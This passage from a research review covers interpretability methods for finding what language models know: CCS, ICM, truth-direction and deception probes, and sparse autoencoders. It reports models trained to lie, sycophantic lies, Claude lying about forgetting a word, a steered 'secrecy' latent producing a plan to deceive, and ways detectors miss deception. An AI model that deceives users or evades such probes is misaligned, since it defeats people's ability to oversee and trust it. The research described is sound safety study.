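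The theorems establish that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can be one of them or that training would find it. CCS is restricted to weighted sums of activations, and a model might have no direction that corresponds to a given arbitrary property. Which probe the training finds depends on inductive biases, meaning whatever in the model, the prompt and the training procedure favours one solution over others with an equal loss. Farquhar and colleagues concede this gap but think the burden of proof lies with those who expect linear probes to find knowledge and little else. The proof doesn't refute the accuracy figures of 2022, but it removes the argument from logical consistency that was supposed to explain them, so what CCS finds remains an empirical question.

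### Banana, Shed and Alice

The Google DeepMind team tested this on three models, mainly Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They trained each type of probe 50 times from different random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had done ten runs and kept the one with the lowest loss.

The first experiment used film reviews, with a random word added to the end of both texts in each contrast pair, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. With ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and a clustering method called k-means all classified the reviews accurately. With the added words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The CCS runs differed only in their random start, but their results split into groups, and a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Probes trained with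 labels still worked, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations.

This puzzled a commenter on the team's post, *Discussion*, because a probe that detected only "Banana" would give the same score to both halves of a pair, which is as inconsistent as a probe can be. One of the researchers answered that the probe detects a combination of words. It gives a high score to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low score to the other two combinations. Normalisation removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but not this combination. The researchers could not remove it without breaking CCS, because the intended probe also detects a combination, of the ending with the actual sentiment of the review.

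A weighted sum can detect such a combination only if the model has a separate direction for it. The researcher said the team had seen this in unpublished plots, and speculated that models often represent combinations this way because it makes later computation easier. The commenter, who had made many such plots, had never noticed it and said it would be "shocking" if it were true in general. The experiment shows that linear probes can learn a distractor, at least in this set-up, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker.

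The second experiment used something more natural than random bananas. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review's sentiment. All three methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the actual sentiment. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the pattern was clear. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not track her opinion at all, since a probe that checks whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one earlier in the text would produce the same results. Telling the model that people always copy Alice also encourages this result to some degree.

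The third experiment doesn't have that weakness. Alice sorts texts by topic and answers correctly unless the text is about a company, when she always gives the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt explains this with examples but doesn't include her answer to the final question. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies and were accurate on every other topic. This is close to the failure that mattered most for alignment, in which a probe's output matches what some character would say and looks accurate everywhere else. But PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers, and the effect did not appear on T5-FLAN-XXL.

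In a fourth test, the researchers added no distractor and varied only the instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Asking the model to interpret each question literally and avoid myths made the probes more accurate than using the plain prompt, especially with PCA and k-means. The accuracy of a probe that detects the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such wording, and nobody could tell which prompt produced the more accurate probe without already having the right answers.

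The team also reported a failed attempt to show that CCS picks up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance. The probes they found were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They offered several explanations, including a bug and a model too weak to detect the pattern. Most of them still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90–95%, and one gave it 75%. They said they were less confident than before, but these probabilities are still high after a null result.

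### Why the authors gave up on CCS

Farquhar and colleagues had hoped to build a deception detector by comparing a model's statements with what CCS finds inside it. They doubted CCS more strongly (over 95%) than unsupervised consistency-based methods in general (70%).

The gap between the two figures makes sense, because the theorems apply only to the CCS loss, and someone might find a more specific property than negation-consistency. The case against the wider class rests on a conjecture. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Each set would be about as consistent as the model's own beliefs, so more consistency tests would not show which set is the model's. Burns had expected only a handful of truth-like features to check. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, but admit they have no solid empirical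 evidence for this.

They mainly disagreed with the CCS paper about whether the features CCS had found included the model's own knowledge. The beliefs of a simulated, well-informed person would agree with human labels on nearly every question in these datasets. They named three things that would change their minds: evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, a loss designed in a way that gives strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge, or an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has recovered. Later unsupervised methods face the same challenge. One commenter went further and argued that a model trained only to imitate human text has no knowledge of its own, only simulations of many people.

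### What survives

Contrast pairs still look useful. They are easy to make and need no labels, and applying plain PCA to them gives nearly the accuracy of the full method. Even Farquhar and colleagues, who reject the claim that CCS discovers knowledge, think contrast pairs may remain useful for studying models.

The other finding that has held up is that information related to truth is often easy to read from a model's activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), an experimental paper that shares its name with the 2021 report, tested this on models trained to give false answers in certain contexts, which the CCS paper had left to future work. Probes of the middle layers, trained with or without labels, generalized well from contexts where the model answered truthfully to those where it didn't, and from easy questions to hard ones. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* separated simple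 true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

It is less clear how far this extends to models that have learned to lie. *Did You Lie* (2026) compares lying on instruction with lying that developers have trained into a model. Detectors based on activations or on the model's output probabilities had median balanced accuracy (0.5 is guessing) between 0.81 and 0.85 when models lied on instruction, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on 13 models trained to lie.

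## Did later unsupervised methods deliver what the truth-direction search promised?

The Google DeepMind team that gave up on CCS also doubted similar methods. If everyone had agreed, researchers might have abandoned both CCS and its aim, which was to find out what a model knows without relying on people to say what is true. That aim matters most for questions that people can't answer.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which, like CCS, needs no human labels. Its co-authors include two researchers involved in the earlier work, Collin Burns, who was the CCS paper's first author, and Fabien Roger, who had found 20 truth directions where readers had hoped for one.

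### Labels that predict one another

CCS searches a model's activations for a direction. ICM instead searches for a set of labels, marking each example in a batch, such as a solution to a maths problem, "true" or "false". The researchers then put the labelled examples into the model's prompt, or train the model on them, so that it can judge new ones.

ICM prefers labels that the model can guess from one another. If "true" marks the correct solutions and "false" the wrong ones, a model that can recognise correct maths can infer any label from the rest. If the labels are random, it can't. Wen and colleagues call this *mutual predictability*:

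$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$. The full score of a set of labels $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D).$$

$I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked "true". Without it, ICM could get a high score by giving every example the same label. This almost always happened on one dataset when the researchers removed the consistency rule.

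$\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Wen and colleagues start it at 50. With natural logarithms, raising the model's probability for a single label from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 50 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.6), or about 20, to the score. A contradictory pair subtracts only 2, because the sum counts it once for each member. Labels with many contradictions can therefore still score well, so ICM repairs the contradictions in a separate step.

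Trying every set of labels is infeasible, since 1,000 examples allow $2^{1000}$ of them. ICM starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, fixes any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps a change that raises the score and usually rejects one that lowers it, with rejection becoming more likely as the search goes on. Because ICM can return to earlier examples, bad initial labels do limited damage. On one dataset, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

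### Results against human labels

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The supplied labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they are the judgements of single human annotators. ICM came within about a point of the results from correct labels and beat those from the annotators' labels. The blog task comes closest to the original aim, because the people Wen and colleagues hired got only 60% of the pairs right.

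The researchers were sceptical of their own results, which seemed "too good to be true". They reran the experiment on a copy of the data without labels, and a co-author replicated the findings with separate code. They also randomly changed correct labels until the set was only as accurate as ICM's. The model did worse with these labels than with ICM's, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why ICM's labels work well.

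In the most ambitious test, ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and Wen and colleagues used these to train a reward model, which scores responses to guide a chatbot's training. According to an earlier summary on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, where most of the team worked, another model rated a chatbot trained this way from Claude 3.5 Haiku above its human-supervised counterpart. In the revised paper, which uses the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the two chatbots are level on average. The ICM version does better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

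ICM's lead over human labels also shrank as the models improved. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, the ICM reward model beat one trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. With 5,000 human labels, Sonnet's human-supervised reward model was better than its ICM one. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to win once models are far better than people at the tasks. They may be right, but these figures don't yet support that prediction.

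### Poems about the sun

To find ICM's limits, Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and counted that one as better. The model was not told about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing at which poem was better. They conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts that are already *salient* to the model, meaning prominent in how it understands the task.

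Nobody could have passed this test without being told about the sun, so failing it is, on its own, a mild limitation. It is more worrying when the model does represent the truth but something else is more salient. Farquhar and colleagues found this fault in CCS, whose probes could pick up a character's opinion instead of the facts. Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses the problem because it requires much more than logical consistency. But a widely shared set of mistaken beliefs can also be mutually predictable, since someone who knows a few of the beliefs can guess the rest.

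*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a favourable follow-up, applied ICM to the opinions of different personas, including people from particular countries. On one survey dataset ICM scored 71.7%, compared with 71.2% using the correct labels, although some countries showed no gain. This is a success for anyone who wants a chatbot to represent many viewpoints, but it makes the worry about the original aim more concrete, because it suggests that ICM can find many coherent sets of opinions and that the model's own view of the facts would be only one of them.

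*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods work. Labels that are jointly probable under a pretrained model are simple relative to that model, and favouring simple solutions protects against overfitting. The argument seems plausible for ordinary tasks, but a model trained on human writing may also assign high probability to common human errors.

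### Simpler methods come close

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM account for its performance. They built methods that need less compute and don't directly optimize mutual predictability, though repeated relabelling may still improve it.

On Alpaca, the model scored within a point as well with one randomly labelled example as with several correctly labelled ones. The model apparently uses the example to infer what kind of task it faces, and the label hardly matters. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. *Bootstrapping*, which uses the model's answers from one round as the example labels for the next, helped close such gaps. On both datasets, training the model on its own first answers, after removing contradictions, almost matched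 training on correct labels.

Results on TruthfulQA looked different, but Shrivastava and colleagues found a possible leak of label information. The dataset gives several responses to each question, and the consistency rule groups responses that share the same *correct* label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. If the responses in a group name different cities and are all wrong, the rule requires them to be either all true or all false. The model then needs to recognise only one as wrong to classify the others correctly.

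They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the same settings, its label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. Knowing when to stop at the peak would require correct labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems. This doesn't make the original results wrong, and Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei report that ICM beat their baselines on moral judgements with four models.

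"Matching correct labels" was also a less demanding standard than it sounds, because Wen and colleagues had used fewer than 3,000 training examples per task. With the full training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca, training on correct labels gained about ten more percentage points, while the low-compute unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test whether ICM would also fall behind.

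Finally, they compared CCS with a probe that applies mutual predictability to activations, and the two did about equally well. Both in effect look for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin, so ICM's large lead over CCS may come more from prompting and training the model than from a better definition of truth.

### Stress tests

The standard datasets are easy for unsupervised methods. They contain about as many true examples as false ones, every example has a definite answer, and nothing in them is more salient than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, PCA and several other methods, including a probe trained on an easy labelled task (which of two numbers is larger). They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because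 it had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

The first test added distractions to GSM8K. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The second test used a dataset of political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. Only probes that combined many PCA directions avoided this, and that approach failed on another dataset. So naming the wanted concept in the prompt isn't enough to ensure that these methods find it.

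The second test, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, was closer to a real safety task. Attacks are rare in practice, so Canavan and colleagues used training sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. Only the probe trained on comparing numbers scored above 0.75 AUROC. It reached 0.87 on a large model but only 0.67 on a small one.

For the third test, they mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from within the maths problems. This share would be near 100% for an ideal method and 50% for one that treated both kinds alike. All the methods tested stayed below 60%. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapping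 ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues admit that some of these datasets are artificial. Methods that train the whole model might do better, and so might ICM, but given how its stand-in performed, it is now up to ICM's supporters to run the test.

### More than one truth direction

Other researchers kept looking for truth in activations but went back to using labels. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, explained in 2024 why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. It describes the activations for a statement as approximately

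$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ tracks truth in general, while $t_P$ reverses under negation.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, truth lies along $t_G - t_P$ instead, so the probe's signal is

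$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If the two directions have the same length, the signal disappears. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels negated statements the wrong way round. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the directions. The resulting classifier also detected lies in role-play scenarios with 94% accuracy, compared with 73% for CCS.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated this analysis across all the layers of a similar model. In early layers $t_P$ dominates, and probes trained on affirmative statements sorted negated ones almost perfectly backwards. The two directions are about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and $t_G$ dominates in later layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a description of one stage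 in the model's processing.

They also found that truth directions work much better for recalled facts than for answers that need several steps. A probe that could check a claim about two cities scored only 0.57 when the model had to count cities in a list of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The longer statements may partly explain the difference, and the models were small.

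Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and events in fiction. The probes transferred well from one kind to another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together, along with these lies, worked on all of them. So a general direction exists, but finding it took labelled examples of the lies that the other probes had missed.

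The newest method needs fewer labels. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show a model the same input under different instructions, for example asking for "Yes" or "No" and then for "A" or "B". CCS subtracts paired activations to find the truth, whereas this method subtracts them to find directions that reflect how the model has to express its answer, then removes those directions from an ordinary probe. When the model was asked whether an answer was incorrect instead of correct, the plain probe's score fell from 0.815 to 0.650, while the cleaned probe scored 0.802. Finding the directions takes no labels, but training the main probe does.

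### Deception probes trained with labels

Other researchers try only to detect whether a model is being deceptive, not to recover everything it knows. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on a model's activations under paired instructions to be honest or dishonest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on a role-playing test and got an AUROC of 0.963. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive ones. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) report more than 90% accuracy at detecting deceptive arguments, though probes on their smallest models did no better than chance.

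These probes are currently more useful than CCS, but they solve a different problem. Their labels are easy to produce because they record only which instruction the model received, but as with Kumar's probes, good results may not carry over to unprompted deception. Ying and colleagues found that both their own probes and those from earlier work missed sycophantic lies. *Caught in the Act* reports between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a single universal probe improved the score by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception afterwards would have improved it by 0.108. To get that larger improvement in practice, an operator would have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

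### How much of the aim has been met?

Later unsupervised methods have delivered much of what the search promised for questions that people can already answer. In 2022 CCS was 12.5 percentage points behind a probe trained with labels, whereas on small training sets ICM and even some simpler methods now nearly match training on correct labels. Most of this evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, as does most of the evidence against relying on these methods. Roger co-wrote the ICM paper, the comparison with simpler methods and the stress tests. The criticism is more credible because it comes partly from someone who helped to develop ICM.

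There has been much less progress on questions that people can't answer. The blog task came closest, but Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model already got about 75% right when asked directly, compared with 78% with correct labels, so there was little hidden knowledge left to elicit. Farquhar and colleagues had asked for an objective way to tell a model's own knowledge from its simulation of someone else's, and none of the later methods provides one. The research aim was sound and continued after CCS was dropped, but the main objection to CCS still applies to its successors. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Without correct labels to check against, people might not discover that the method didn't work until it failed catastrophically.

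## What did the first sparse autoencoder results show?

CCS and its successors search a language model only for its judgement of what is true. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break a model's activations into parts that a person can name, without deciding in advance which parts to look for.

### Neurons with several meanings

The obvious approach of studying single neurons, each of which contributes one number to the activations, often fails because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. In a small language model, one neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. In an older image classifier, one neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of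 cars.

A possible cause is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature has its own direction and only a few features are active at once, they interfere with each other very little. For example, features for Korean and Russian can share neurons because the two languages rarely appear in the same text.

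Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to build models without superposition, and even trained some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still had mixed meanings, because training reduces loss and a mixed neuron can give a lower loss than a neuron with one meaning. For example, a model might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and read four equally common kinds of text, each with its own next word. If the neuron is on only for the first kind, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two of the four kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The team gave up on redesigning the model and tried to separate the features after training.

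### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uses for SAEs, early ones from 2011 and 2014 took in images and learned interpretable features such as edges. With a language model, the input is a list of activations, $x$. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use an encoder that calculates a value $f_i$ for each latent, and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from those values:

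$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. Each latent works like a linear probe that nobody has trained for a particular concept, and $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the $w$'s, $b$'s, $d$'s and $c$ to minimise, on average,

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|.$$

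The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is low when few latents are active. The penalty includes the length of each direction $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to match.

Suppose a model has two neurons and three features. Korean text has the direction (1, 0), HTTP requests have (0, 1) and DNA sequences have (0.6, 0.8), so both neurons are polysemantic. An SAE with three latents could separate these texts.

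| Text | Activations $(h_1, h_2)$ | Latent 1: ReLU$(h_1 - h_2)$ | Latent 2: ReLU$(h_2 - 2h_1)$ | Latent 3: ReLU$(h_1 + h_2 - 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP request | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DNA sequence | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For the DNA text, the decoder gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. Using two latents, 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), is also perfect, so the loss differs only in the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.5 for one latent and 0.7 for two.

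The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If the third latent has the value $f$, the loss on the DNA text is $(5 - f)^2 + 0.1f$, which is lowest at 4.95 rather than 5. Templeton and colleagues call this underestimation *shrinkage* and believe it significantly harms SAEs. The method also depends on features rarely occurring together. A text that combined Korean at strength 3 with an HTTP request at strength 4 would produce the same activations as the DNA text, (3, 4), and the SAE would activate the DNA latent.

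The early papers also use the word "features" for the latents, although they needed to show that a latent matches a feature of the model.

### Small models in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small open models, the larger with 410 million parameters. A typical run took less than an hour on one graphics card, so almost any research group could try the method.

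Two language models scored the latents automatically. GPT-4 read passages in which a latent was active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the latent would be on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one dictionary included one for the letter W and words beginning with it, which scored 0.55, and one for legal terms, which scored 0.19. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, meaning that predicted activity tended to be slightly higher where actual activity was lower.

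These scores are modest, but the paper's claim was comparative. On average, the latents scored well above neurons, random directions, and the directions found by PCA and independent component analysis, a related statistical technique. The advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly vanished by the last. The latents also gave finer control over the model's output. In sentences like "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to supply a name from earlier in the text, the researchers could change its answer by editing fewer latents than PCA directions.

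The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing among) rose from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on it and focused on one with 4,096. One latent in that dictionary responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text on which the latent was active and 98% of the text on which it was strongly active. No single neuron had a similar pattern. The team picked this example because it was easy to check.

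To judge more typical latents, one team member rated a random selection of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons look clear to someone who sees only their strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. He was only one rater, and he was judging his own team's work, but automated tests also favored the latents. Using descriptions of the latents, Anthropic's model Claude could tell which words a latent made more likely 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

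The paper also includes a sanity check similar to one Adebayo and colleagues ran on saliency maps. The researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single word or symbol, and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that the original latents reflected something the model had learned rather than just patterns in the text. In another test, they trained a second model from a different random start and looked for the closest match to each latent. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

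Larger dictionaries divided the same subject more finely, which the team called *feature splitting*. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A dictionary with 4,096 had three, including one for base64 that encoded readable text, which nobody had thought to look for. That discovery is probably the best early argument for searching without labels, but feature splitting also makes it hard to say how many features a model has.

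### Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Templeton and colleagues reported the results of that engineering in May 2024, after training three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Latents still in use | Latents for San Francisco |
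|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

A dead latent is one that was never active across 10 million pieces of text. The last column shows why the number of latents isn't the same as the number of concepts, although Anthropic wrote in an information sheet that it had uncovered "many millions of features".

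On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many latents responded to the same thing in different languages and in pictures, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. One was active when programs in several programming languages contained a misspelt variable name or a division by zero, but not when English prose contained a typo. When the researchers increased its activation, the model reported an error in a program that had none.

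Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 activations for each of four latents with simple meanings, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, and weak ones less so. When 100 random latents were compared with 100 random neurons, the latents were again easier to interpret. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring *sensitivity*, which is how reliably a latent becomes active when its concept is present. A latent that is active only when its concept is present can still miss most of the cases that matter, which would make it unreliable for detecting that concept.

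### The Golden Gate Bridge

One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and on a photograph of the bridge. The researchers fixed its value throughout the text at ten times the highest they had observed, and left unchanged the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked about it. With this change, it said that it was the bridge, and it mentioned the bridge in reply to almost anything. Anthropic concluded in its announcement that such features "causally shape the model's behavior".

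This test could have failed. The researchers had worked out what the latent meant from the texts that activated it, and training had used no information about its effect on the model's answers. That effect still matched the meaning they had inferred, so the direction is connected to the concept both in what activates it and in what it makes the model write.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence about what the latent does in normal use. Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a latent to values outside its observed range to get interesting effects. They suspected that related latents are normally active together, so changing only one requires a more extreme value. The phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" also activated latents for the word "bridge" in several languages, for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and for landmarks in general. This SAE, at least, evidently split the model's representation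 of the bridge across several latents.

It also did not show that an SAE was needed to get this effect. The natural baseline is to steer with the difference in activations between a few relevant prompts and a few unrelated ones. The team tried this in some case studies, and it mostly failed where the latents had worked. But they used only a handful of examples and wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the advantage would matter in practice.

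### A complete inventory

Cunningham and colleagues ended their paper with the hope that SAEs were a step towards *enumerative safety*, which they called an "ambitious dream" of the field. The goal was to explain a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone or do anything else dangerous.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all. Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it occurred in the training text. Roughly, a concept that occurs once in a billion words and symbols needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The team thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of a full set, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more computing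 power than training the model had.

Even a very long list of latents might not include everything the model can represent. The model can represent New York City without a latent for it, by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". A safety inspector who finds no latent for a dangerous plan therefore can't conclude that the model is unable to represent that plan.

There was also no rigorous way to check whether a list of features was correct. The loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, which Templeton and colleagues admitted are only proxies for what they cared about. When the paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, they wrote in the abstract that they lacked rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features "faithfully capture model computations".

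### Detecting deception

More evidence supported the hope of detecting deception, since the team found latents for secrecy, manipulation and "treacherous turns". When they raised the secrecy latent to five times its maximum activation, Claude's private notes included a plan to lie to the user. Anthropic suggested that the techniques might one day be used to monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour "such as deceiving the user".

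In a case study, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed that it had, although it can't forget a word that is still in the text it is processing. Just before the answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Raising this latent to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Raising a latent for honesty also made it answer truthfully.

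This corrected one answer that the researchers already knew was false. To detect deception, a latent would have to be active when a model is deceiving someone and inactive when it merely reads or writes about deception. The treacherous-turn latent was most active on internet comments and dialogue about companies, prosecutors and others who break their word. Templeton and colleagues themselves distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. They wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seemed as if they could be.

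### Reception and growth

Anthropic's 2024 announcement spoke of "a significant advance", and others agreed. Willison (2024), a technology blogger, wrote of "big advances" on the day the paper came out. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) raised the prospect of chatbots that would be "much easier to understand and control", but also reported that the list of features was incomplete and the method expensive. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024) made a stronger claim in its headline, although nobody had yet used the latents to audit anything.

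Templeton and colleagues wrote that the two 2023 papers caused "significant excitement" and "a flurry of work" among researchers. Scaling up SAEs became a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team, which had 18 members in May 2024 and was hiring. The team's largest dictionary had grown 256-fold in eight months. Other groups, including Neel Nanda's, also made SAEs a priority.

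## Why did confidence in sparse autoencoders fall?

The first SAE papers compared latents mostly with neurons and random directions, and seldom with the methods people would otherwise use to detect a concept or change a model's behaviour. Several groups made that comparison in early 2025, and the SAEs usually did worse. Other researchers tried SAEs on random networks, trained the same SAE twice, or checked the benchmarks. Some of the results count against current ways of training SAEs, and others against the scores used to judge them. A few cast doubt on the hope that a model has one true list of features for an SAE to find.

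### Detecting harmful requests

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped with a task that mattered in its own right, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, including any that correlate with harmful requests only by coincidence in the training data. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents, each representing a concept, to rely less on such coincidental correlations and therefore do better on unfamiliar data.

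They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text that tries to get a model to ignore its safety training) to some harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only for the number of words in the text. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 examples from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

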